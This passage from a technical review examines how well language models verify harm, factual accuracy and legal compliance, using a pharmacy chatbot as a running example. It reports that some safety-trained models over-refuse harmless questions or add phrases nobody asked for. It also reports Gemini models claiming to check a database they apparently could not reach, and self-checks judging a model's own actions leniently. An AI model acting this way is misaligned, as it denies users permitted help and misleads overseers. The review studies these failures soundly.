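Harm can also build up over many small steps. A customer might ask each day whether one more tablet would be all right, and each reply could seem reasonable on its own. A verifier that reads only the latest reply can't detect the total dose, so it needs the earlier conversation or a program that counts the doses. Similarly, a sequence of an agent's actions can be harmful even when each action is harmless, and the problem is worse because models judge the risk of their own actions leniently. The verifier then needs to review a record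 of all the actions, again in a new conversation.

### When experts disagree about harm

Even specialists may not agree on which replies are harmful. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to agree on the scales, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of harm.

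The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies. A value below 0.40 counts as poor. The eight values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, with 0.186 for the severity of harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the figure for severity only to 0.406.

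A narrow range of ratings may partly explain these low values. One psychiatrist's ratings on both harm scales averaged above 4.7 out of 5, and correlations tend to fall when raters see little difference between replies. But the psychiatrists also disagreed most where mistakes could be most serious. Individual ratings differed from the average by about 0.60 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies that risked punishing behaviour related to ADHD.

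Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists applied different clinical philosophies. One looked first for direct harm. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not seek help. The third emphasised cultural context and the many things an AI doesn't know about its user.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. The safety-first psychiatrist accepted a reply that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The culture-focused psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional. In 163 of the 170 cases where the safety-first psychiatrist gave a 4, the culture-focused psychiatrist gave a 2.

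A model could easily check either rule. But when developers ask whether a reply has "appropriate boundaries", the verifier has to choose a rule for them. Averaging the experts' ratings doesn't solve this, because a model trained to predict a 3 would learn a standard that neither psychiatrist holds. Developers should choose a rule with clinical advice, write it down and have the verifier check replies against it.

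Agreement was better on the more obvious harms in SalamahBench, where the two experts gave 86% of replies the same safety label (Cohen's kappa 0.71). The scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that measured recall is more meaningful for dangerous instructions than for crisis support.

### False alarms and refusals

A model can avoid nearly all harmful replies by refusing nearly everything. Earlier assistants from Bai and colleagues often gave stock answers such as "I can't answer that", because human raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Constitutional AI almost eliminated these answers, but too much training made the assistant overly harsh or led it to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

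Ding and colleagues measured both safety and over-refusal. They compared their method with a safety reminder in the prompt, examples of safe answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning on safe answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | XSTest questions refused |
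|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 34% | 6% |
| | Safety reminder | 11% | 26% |
| | Examples in the prompt | 0% | 18% |
| | Fine-tuning on safe answers | 4% | 12% |
| | SDGO | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 81% | 2% |
| | Safety reminder | 41% | 4% |
| | Examples in the prompt | 29% | 3% |
| | Fine-tuning on safe answers | 6% | 17% |
| | SDGO | 0% | 6% |

Every defence increased refusals, though SDGO offered the best balance. Defences can also make a model worse at other tasks. Putting examples in the prompt stopped all the attacks on Llama but lowered its score on school mathematics from 88% to 33%, a drop that a developer who measured only attacks would have missed.

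The wording of the check matters too. Chacón Menke and Tan found through trial and error that naming the kinds of harm, and telling the model to recommend refusal only "if necessary", prevented needless changes to harmless answers. They did not report how large the effect was.

If 10 of a pharmacy chatbot's 1,000 replies were harmful, a guard model with the recall and false-alarm rate that Qwen3Guard showed in SalamahBench would catch about 9 of them and flag about 180 harmless ones. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because every reply in that test answered a harmful prompt, and replies to ordinary questions about medicines should be easier to recognise as harmless. Even so, refusing to answer whenever a reply is flagged would be unwise, because a customer who gets no answer may take the medicine anyway. The system could instead redraft the reply or send the question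 to a pharmacist.

The pharmacy's test set should therefore include harmless questions that sound alarming, such as a parent asking how much paracetamol is too much for a toddler. The verifier should pass a clear and correct answer to that question, and developers should count a refusal as an error.

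## Factual accuracy

Two studies seem to disagree about whether language models can check facts. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models answer 3,610 trivia questions and filter the answers using their own verdicts. The largest model was right only 41% of the time, which left many errors to remove, but filtering changed its accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. No model gained as much as one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can answer correctly only if its training covered the fact, and that a verifier with the same training adds little. Davidson and colleagues found that models can confirm a fact before they can produce it, and that they keep this ability for longer.

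The main difference is that Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, as in a self-check, while Davidson and colleagues gave the models answers to judge.

### Confirming a fact before recalling it

It is hard to study how models learn real facts, because nobody knows how often each one appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore used 150 invented facts about subjects such as medicine, politics and religion, each stated in ten differently worded sentences. They trained a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences alone.

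The study tested recall with open questions. It asked each yes-or-no question in two forms, whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model couldn't do well by always agreeing. It also checked that the models had not started to claim that invented drugs cured malaria.

The experiment had three phases:

1. **Acquisition.** Every model could confirm the facts first. Recall usually caught up with more training, but the smaller Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, fell steadily and gave no sign of the gap.
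2. **Continued training.** The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. Recall collapsed, while the ability to confirm facts levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in those that had spent longer on the invented facts.
3. **Updating.** Starting again from models that had learned the facts, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence. Davidson and colleagues call the result a "multi-verse" state, because the models gave the new answer but confirmed both.

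The updated sentences never stated that the old answer had become wrong, and real updates often don't either. Commercial models showed a milder version of the same fault when asked whether a song held a certain position on the American music chart in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting the song that held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

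### Basketball, share prices and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on public records from 2002 to 2024. They used closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which the press covers heavily; basketball scores, which it covers less; and winning lottery numbers, which few people write about after the draw. Models could neither recall nor confirm the most obscure facts. They could confirm but not recall facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for the best-covered facts.

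Basketball scores from around 2013 fell in the middle. GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of them, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If these rates held for its own answers, then out of every 100 answers it would accept 40 of the 50 right ones and 6 of the 50 wrong ones. It would therefore accept 46% of its answers, and 87% of those would be right.

The researchers made the false scores by changing true ones at random by up to ten points, so a filter that did this well on them may not do as well on GPT 5.4's own mistakes.

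More reasoning did not make the models better at rejecting false statements overall. Across the three kinds of record, GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of true statements at medium reasoning effort, up from 82% at low effort, but rejected only 61% of false ones, down from 64%. The smaller GPT 5.4 mini rejected 43% of false statements at medium effort, down from 54% at low. Recall barely changed in either model.

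Developers might hope to catch more errors by asking another company's model. Davidson and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash the same statements and counted how often both were wrong. The table compares that rate with the rate expected if their errors were unrelated.

| | Share index | Basketball | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted a false statement | 3.0% | 17.2% | 40.2% |
| Relative to unrelated errors | 3.3 times | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |
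| Both rejected a true statement | 0.4% | 2.4% | 8.2% |
| Relative to unrelated errors | 2.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

Some overlap between two models' errors is unsurprising, since a fact that few people wrote about is hard for any model. Checking with a second model still helps, but developers can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how many false statements will pass both.

### Why a model's own errors are harder to reject

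*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean et al., 2026) compares a model's own errors with errors from elsewhere. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and then judged its answers. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

GPT-4o also wrote three kinds of wrong answer for 1,929 of the questions. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those unrelated to the question. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. The prompt attributed the answers to "the candidate", so the higher rate wasn't simply due to a label identifying them as Gemma's.

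There are two likely reasons for the difference. First, Gemma gave the answer to which it assigned the highest probability, and whatever raised that probability can also lead it to judge the answer correct. Second, Gemma's own errors were on questions it couldn't answer, while GPT-4o's wrong answers covered all the questions. Gemma could answer most of these, which made the wrong answers easy to reject. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, but both apply when a model checks its own answers.

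A model is sometimes better at catching its own errors than another model's. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on difficult mathematics, GPT-5 was worse at rejecting wrong responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro than at rejecting its own, while Gemini was worst at rejecting its own wrong responses.

At Gemma's acceptance rates, about 91% of its trivia answers would pass the check, and 82% of those would be right, compared with 75.5% of all its answers. This six-point improvement is much smaller than one would expect from the basketball figures, but larger than the gap Song and colleagues found.

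The two studies used different measures, as well as different models and questions. Kumaran and colleagues took one answer per question, so the check could improve accuracy by rejecting answers to questions that Gemma couldn't answer correctly. Song and colleagues took 128 answers per question, and their gap measures only whether the check favours better answers to the same question. A verifier that gave all 128 answers the same low score because the question was too hard would have a gap of zero. Factual self-checks are therefore more useful in a system that can decline to answer than in one that generates answers until one passes.

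Redrafting also fails when the model never produces the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, on subjects such as authors and record labels, from three small models. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. Choosing the best answer with a classifier trained on the model's internal activity raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. With the same classifier, accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing. The models could therefore sometimes recognise a right answer they had not given in 1,000 attempts. This is consistent with both of the studies that seemed to conflict.

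Another possible explanation, from Davidson and colleagues, is that the models in Song and colleagues' study had seen the facts often enough to both recall and confirm them. This is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 41%, unless the models had rarely seen most of the remaining facts. It may explain part of the result, but the difference between a model's own answers and supplied ones has more direct support.

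### Signals from the model itself

Developers can find out how reliable an answer is by asking the model whether it is right or wrong. They can also use the model's stated confidence, the probability it assigns to the word "True", the agreement between several answers, or its replies to separate questions about each claim.

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to rate its confidence in its answers by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74. The probability Gemma gave to the words of its answer did about as well, at 0.76.

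Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this by grouping answers with similar confidence and calculating

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Stated confidence was off by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for word probabilities. Developers can reduce this error with a labelled sample, for instance by treating "Almost certain" as 80% if that is how often such answers are right, but this doesn't improve the AUROC.

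Developers can show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability that the next word is "True". Across three models and four kinds of fact, Gekhman and colleagues found that this probability ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the probability of generating each answer did. One of their examples also shows the method's weakness. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus, and BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

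| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 |

Gemma firmly rejected Stellantis, an answer it would hardly ever give, but rated its own favourite wrong answer slightly above "Volvo".

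**Agreement across samples.** SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, has a model write several answers to the same prompt and looks for sentences in one that the others contradict. The idea, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is that a model tends to be more consistent about what it knows. Semantic entropy uses the same idea but first groups the answers by meaning, so that "yes" and "that's fine" count as the same answer. The score is

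semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers to a question mean yes, the entropy is 0. If five mean yes and five mean no, it is 0.69. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that consistency methods need no extra training data but are expensive, because the model has to answer many times.

**Separate verification questions.** The model can also break a reply into claims, then answer a question about each one without seeing the reply. For the pharmacy, the questions might be "How does ibuprofen affect bleeding?" and "What does warfarin do?" This prevents the model from just agreeing with its draft, but it must then recall the answers. Davidson and colleagues found that models are worse at recalling an answer than at confirming one they are given.

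Checking an answer with a narrow question can work better than solving the whole problem again. When Jin and colleagues had models check a single distinction on medical scans, the models withdrew 23.9% of the wrong answers they had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. It is unclear whether this carries over to facts in text, because a model can't recheck a fact it never learned the way it can look at a scan again.

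Developers need to ask for a check explicitly, because models don't always correct false statements that they can identify. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models were less likely to object to a false statement when it was part of a request for information than when they were asked to verify it. They also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. A user who writes, "My textbook says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so how much can I take?" might get a dose from a model that would have rejected the claim if asked about it directly.

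### Consistent falsehoods

Signals of doubt can identify an error only if the model is unsure. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that a model makes confidently because it has learned a misleading association. For example, a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The same association gives the right answer when the sentence is about where he studied or worked.

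The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. To classify the errors, they blocked information about a sentence's subject from reaching the point where the model makes its prediction. If this changed the prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated. Otherwise, they called it unassociated, meaning that the model had produced the answer without drawing much on its stored information about the subject.

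For Llama, the probability of the answer separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86, but for associated errors the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. The best classifier trained on internal activity scored 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. Methods based on agreement across samples also performed poorly on associated errors. Some similarity inside the model is expected, because the researchers defined these errors by how much they resembled correct recall, but the failure of answer probability is a separate finding.

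Associated errors made up about 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% for the best-known subjects and about 1% for the most obscure, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Users probably ask mostly about well-known subjects, so a check that works on obscure trivia may miss a larger share of the errors they see.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested several hallucination detection methods, including one adapted from SelfCheckGPT. Their scores reflected whether an answer stayed the same when the prompt changed more than whether it was correct.

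The pharmacy chatbot may have learned to associate ibuprofen strongly with back pain and with a 400 mg dose. If it wrongly answers "yes" in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero and its stated confidence is probably high. Taking more samples would then make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Declining to answer

When a model is unsure, it can abstain, for example by telling the customer to ask a pharmacist. How sure it should be before answering depends on the cost of an error. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining does neither, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

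c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. This rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated near that threshold, so developers have to check its calibration on questions like those their customers ask.

Models can learn from their own doubts when to abstain from answering. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained six open models with up to 8 billion parameters to abstain when they had given their answers a low probability. On short factual questions, this worked about as well as training on answers labelled right or wrong. The method doesn't need labelled answers, but it can't teach a model to doubt answers it gives confidently.

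Training a model on labelled errors doesn't solve that problem either. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of this kind, but also 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It refused questions that led to associated errors about as often, at 28%. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

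Davidson and colleagues found that some commercial models abstain sensibly on open questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined most often on lottery numbers, less often on basketball scores and least often on the share index, so it declined more often on topics it was less able to answer. But no model declined a yes-or-no question about the same facts. GPT 5.4 nano, the smallest OpenAI model they tested, refused most open questions about the more obscure records, yet gave yes-or-no verdicts that were no better than chance. Gemini models often claimed to check a database before giving a verdict, although they probably had no access to one.

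A verifier should therefore have "cannot tell" as an explicit option, and developers should test whether the verifier ever uses it. They also need to score the answers carefully, because a correct answer can fail to match a reference that omits a valid alternative name (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026). Counting such answers as wrong makes a model look overconfident and, in training, would teach it to refuse questions it can answer.

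### Long answers

Most of this evidence comes from answers of a few words. A longer reply gives a model more chances to be wrong. If a reply contains 20 claims and each independently has a 5% chance of being false, the reply has only a 36% chance of being entirely true.

Suppose the model checks each claim separately and the system deletes those it flags. At the rates Gemma showed on its own trivia answers, the check would catch 32% of false claims and wrongly flag 2% of true ones. The share of replies without a false claim would rise to only 50%, and slightly more than half of the deleted claims would be true. These rates might not hold for claims in running text, but the example shows why a check that seems adequate for single answers can leave errors in many long replies.

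The errors in a long reply may also depend on one another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) argues that one error leads to more, and that this happens faster in larger models. If a chatbot starts by claiming that ibuprofen doesn't affect bleeding, it may go on to recommend a dose and a duration that fit the claim. A verifier that reads the whole reply will find it consistent, so checking each claim on its own is better.

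The same paper applies semantic entropy to individual claims. The model writes 25 versions of the text, and a separate model classifies each version as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score is the entropy over these three groups. A true detail that appears in 12 versions and is missing from the other 13 would have an entropy of 0.69, which looks suspicious, but a claim that all 25 contradict would have an entropy of zero. Developers who use this score therefore also need to count the versions that contradict the claim.

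### Checking against a source

Retrieval gives the verifier outside evidence. The system splits a reply into claims, searches a set of documents for passages about each one, and has the verifier classify whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. The verifier then compares the claim with a passage instead of relying on what it learned in training.

Checking an answer against retrieved documents can catch errors that the model's own signals miss. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains that methods based on self-consistency can't catch a falsehood that a model produces confidently every time, because they never compare the answer with anything outside the model. Suppose someone taking warfarin asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen, and it says yes in all ten samples. A retrieved leaflet that warns against combining the two drugs would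 still contradict the answer. Retrieval also helps when a fact has changed since training and the model continues to confirm the old answer.

Developers could save time and money by searching only when a self-check raises a doubt. At Gemma's rates on trivia, the system would look up about 9% of answers, but more than two-thirds of the errors, about 17% of all answers, would pass without a search. It is safer to decide by subject and search whenever a reply mentions a medicine or a dose, however confident the model is.

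Retrieval can fail too. The search may return the wrong passage, an outdated leaflet, or nothing about the combination of drugs, and a verifier that treats the absence of evidence against a claim as support for it would then approve the reply. Davidson and colleagues, who did not test retrieval, add that a model still has to choose between conflicting passages, and that the sources increasingly contain text written by language models. An article that repeats a common chatbot error would appear to confirm it.

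The verifier may also ignore a passage that conflicts with what it learned in training, as LLM judges often do with reference answers. Developers can reduce this risk by asking the verifier to quote the sentence that supports each claim and using a program to confirm that the sentence appears in the document. The program catches invented quotations, but it doesn't check whether a quoted sentence supports the claim. A pharmacist who reviews the reply can use the quotation to check that.

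The documents should come from a dated collection that the pharmacy maintains, such as current prescribing information, with withdrawn versions removed. For the ibuprofen reply, the system should search for ibuprofen and warfarin together, because a leaflet's dosing section could support "400 mg three times a day" while the warning about warfarin appears several pages later. If the search finds nothing about the combination, the chatbot should refer the customer to a pharmacist, even if every other claim in the reply has a source.

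## Legal compliance

To label a reply "compliant", a verifier has to settle several questions, most of which need information that isn't in the reply. For example, a current leaflet is enough to check whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but whether a pharmacy's chatbot may lawfully tell a customer so depends on the law where the customer lives, the pharmacy's licence, and perhaps what the regulator counts as "medical advice".

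### The steps of a legal check

| Step | In the pharmacy's case | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the jurisdiction and the rule | Which country's law covers this customer and this service | The customer's location, the company's legal status and a way to search the law |
| Establish what the rule says now | Whether the regulator has amended it | A dated official text |
| Establish the facts | Whether the chatbot named a dose, and whether a pharmacist approved it | The reply for the dose, company records for the approval |
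| Apply the rule to the facts | Whether naming a dose counts as advice | The rule, the facts and sometimes court decisions |
| Judge how certain the result is | Whether the regulator would agree | Official guidance, past cases and some idea of how often experts disagree |

A verifier that sees only the reply can check what the chatbot said, but not which law applies or whether that law has changed. It can also apply a legal rule if the developers add the rule and the other relevant facts to the prompt. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) noted in May that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, pending formal adoption. A verifier that learned the earlier date might well still accept it, as models often do with outdated facts.

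Models do best when the steps are narrow and the documents contain the facts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the entrance exam for the Polish chamber that decides disputes over public contracts. To check formal requirements, such as whether an appeal arrived in time, the models read case files and answered a chain of small questions, including where the contract notice had appeared, which affects the deadline. GPT-4.1 got 98.6% of the yes-or-no requirements right. But none of the models passed the written part of the exam, which required a reasoned judgment. When GPT-4o graded the written answers using the committee's own criteria, its marks often differed from the committee's.

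Some legal requirements concern the form of a document, and a program can check those. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models write 400 material records for the digital passports that the EU will require for batteries. Nearly all the records contained the required information, but only 63.2% matched the technical schema, and only 3.2% passed a full validator. The study tested whether models could write the records, not whether they could judge them, but it shows why a verifier that only looks for the required content could approve a file that other systems would reject.

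### Changing the rule and keeping the case

Developers who give a model a rule usually assume that its verdict depends on that rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested this assumption with five models and 20 domains, including data protection law, money-laundering rules and the content policies of Reddit and X. Each prompt gave a rule and a scenario and asked whether the scenario complied. The researchers then kept the scenario but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another domain, or negated it by changing "must" to "must not".

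| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Verdicts changed by deletion | By a swap | By negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

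Across all five models, deleting the rule changed 5.3% of verdicts. The four general models were correct about 90% of the time, and two of them were slightly more accurate without the rule. Llama Guard classified almost every scenario as compliant. Its developers trained it on fixed categories of harm, so its failure is weak evidence of how guard models trained on legal rules would perform.

One explanation is that most of the cases are easy. Few people would need to read a privacy statute to object to a clinic secretly selling patients' records. Sadhu and colleagues therefore separately examined the cases that a model judged correctly only when given the rule. Each general model had between 94 and 187 such cases out of 3,946. Swapping the rule changed 73–78% of the general models' verdicts in these cases, compared with 8–12% across all cases. The researchers conclude that models do respond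 to the rule in cases where they need it.

This control is weaker than it looks. The researchers picked these cases because deleting the rule had changed the verdict, so it isn't surprising that another change to the rule often did too. They also calculated that 67–72% of verdicts would have changed if the verdicts before and after the swap had been unrelated. Only Llama 3.1 8B was clearly above its expected rate. Only six cases depended on the rule for all four general models, which suggests that the control mostly picked out cases where a particular model was unsure. The general models still got 88–92% of the cases right without the rule, which is better evidence that the cases were easy.

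Other features of the test may have kept verdicts the same. The models had to answer "Compliant" or "Non-compliant", so they couldn't report that the rule was missing. The standard prompt also included only the first 300 characters of each rule, roughly two sentences. It omitted any important clause that came later, so negating a "must" there may not have changed the prompt.

The result doesn't prove that the models ignored the rules or reached wrong verdicts, because a model that learned the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in training could apply it correctly from memory. That stops working when the law changes or a company writes a policy that no model has seen. A developer can't infer from high accuracy on cases like these whether the verifier would notice a changed law or a new policy.

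Quoting a clause of a rule isn't evidence that a model's verdict depends on it. When Sadhu and colleagues had models copy out the most relevant clause before giving a verdict, no model improved significantly, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.8 percentage points on the cases where changes to the rule had made no difference. The comparison is hard to interpret because those cases left little room for improvement and the new prompt also supplied the full rule.

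Verdicts also depend on the rule more in some tasks than in others. When Llama 3.3 70B judged whether contract excerpts supported or contradicted a statement, changing the statement altered 31.8% of its verdicts on average. With the original statement, the model was right 78.6% of the time. Developers should therefore run this test on their own rules and cases.

### Financial rules and a trained guard

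Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report weaker results for general models in *FinGuard*. They derived 35 types of violation, such as misleading marketing and illegal fundraising, from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, and used models to generate customers' questions and replies to them. The test set has 1,020 question-and-reply pairs, and the reply breaks a rule in 315 of them. Three financial experts reviewed the test set's labels.

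The researchers scored each verifier with F1, defined as

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

multiplied here by 100. A verifier that caught 202 of the 315 violations and raised 113 false alarms would score 64.1. One that caught 269 and raised 46 false alarms would score 85.4.

| Verifier | F1 on replies | F1 on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.7 | 33.6 |
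| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.1 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 73.5 | 35.5 |
| FinGuard (8B) | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Flagging everything (calculated) | 47.2 | 84.4 |

FinGuard is Qwen3-8B with further training on about 496,000 examples built from the same documents. The training raised its score on replies from 22.9 to 85.4, well above the scores of models many times its size. As the last row of the table shows, a check that flagged every reply would beat the two small Qwen models, and a check that flagged every question would beat every general model. The paper's main results don't separate missed violations from false alarms, so a bank couldn't tell from them which it would get more of.

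The general models had short definitions of the 35 violations in their prompts, but not the regulations themselves. FinGuard had trained on labels from the same process that produced the test set's initial labels, which the experts then confirmed or corrected. Both facts probably favoured FinGuard somewhat. The experts initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and dropped 30 pairs on which they still disagreed, so the test leaves out some of the hardest cases.

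A trained guard learns the rules as they stood when its developers collected them. Dou and colleagues tried to adapt FinGuard to ten new policy documents by having it generate practice questions from them, and F1 rose from 68.4 to 93.6. But all 100 test questions were violations, so those scores mean the guard caught 52 before the adaptation and 88 after. The test could not show whether the guard also began to flag lawful questions.

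### The EU AI Act and disagreement among lawyers

Frontier models come much closer to experts when the prompt contains the legal text and all the relevant facts. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam proctoring. Three people with legal training rated how likely each excerpt was to comply with one article of the AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten models rated the same excerpts on the same scale, with the article in the prompt.

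Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks were within one point of the median expert's on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.863, and GPT-5's was 0.849. The weakest model, o3 mini, had a kappa of 0.624 and was lenient, marking 54.2% of excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 1.7% lower. Asking GPT-4o to be "harsh" made it less lenient but reduced its overall agreement with the experts.

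The experts also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.651. One excerpt about credit scoring received marks of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that gave a 5 would have matched the reference even though one of the three experts saw a clear violation. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, and the benchmark reflects the law as of September 2025.

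A verifier should report how settled a legal question is, but a single model's confidence is poor evidence of that. Developers could have several lawyers assess a sample of the chatbot's replies for compliance, note which requirements the lawyers disagree on, and avoid relying on the verifier alone for those.

### Which model judges, and whose output

Choosing a verifier is harder because the same one can do well on one legal criterion and badly on another. Dussert had four small models answer yes-or-no questions about 49 sample replies, using criteria from EU law and from French and industry guidance. The table shows how often each model gave the expected answer, averaged over three question orders.

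| Criterion | Qwen3 1.7B | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 65% | 71% | 55% | 53% |
| Human oversight | 67% | 66% | 64% | 40% |
| Avoiding manipulation | 63% | 78% | 77% | 53% |
| Resisting planted instructions | 37% | 81% | 72% | 72% |
| Transparency | 67% | 50% | 64% | 43% |

Phi-4-mini did best overall, and the largest model, Mistral, did worst. Mistral's explanations usually matched its verdicts, so a reader could easily have found them convincing. Assigning each criterion to the model that did best on it scored 72.6%, against 69.1% for Phi-4-mini alone, but Dussert chose the assignments using the same cases that produced the score, which biases it upward.

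With about ten cases per criterion, the margin of error could be as wide as 30 percentage points in either direction. The results are therefore too imprecise to rank these models, but they are a reason to test a judge on each criterion separately. Size may still help, since the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model did far better on FinGuard's test than the 9-billion-parameter one. But FinGuard, with 8 billion parameters, did better than both, so developers can't choose a legal verifier by size.

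Most of these studies test how models judge text from elsewhere rather than their own outputs. In FinGuard's test, Qwen3.5-397B judged some replies it had written, but Dou and colleagues don't report those results separately. Dussert had the four models score their own and one another's replies. None rated its own replies higher on average than the others', and Phi-4-mini rated its own lower, at 0.895 compared with 0.940. That is mildly encouraging, but Phi-4-mini's replies also had the lowest average score across all the judges, so they may have been worse. Without a correct verdict for each reply, the comparison can't rule out that models are lenient towards their own replies. A developer should expect a self-check to catch fewer violations than these figures suggest, unless a test on the model's own outputs shows otherwise.

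### Privacy and copyright

Some privacy violations are visible in a reply, such as disclosing a stranger's home address. But whether the company had permission to share it depends on records outside the reply, and the details of the law vary by country.

Zhang, Ran and Tang (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?*, tested whether models could connect the code of real apps to the privacy laws of Brazil, Singapore and Canada. They asked six models to name the legal articles violated by a file, class, line or short snippet of code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 0.33 out of 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.05. The score heavily penalises uneven results across laws and tasks, so 0.33 does not mean that Claude was right a third of the time. The models did better on isolated snippets than when they had to give consistent answers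 for files, classes and lines, and a model that did well under one country's law often did worse under another's. A verifier that has passed a test on the GDPR may therefore still need a separate test on Brazilian law.

The order of the questions can affect a model's answers. On data privacy, Phi-4-mini gave the expected answer 77.5% of the time with the questions in Dussert's original order and 52.5% when they were shuffled. Developers can easily check for this by shuffling their own list of requirements.

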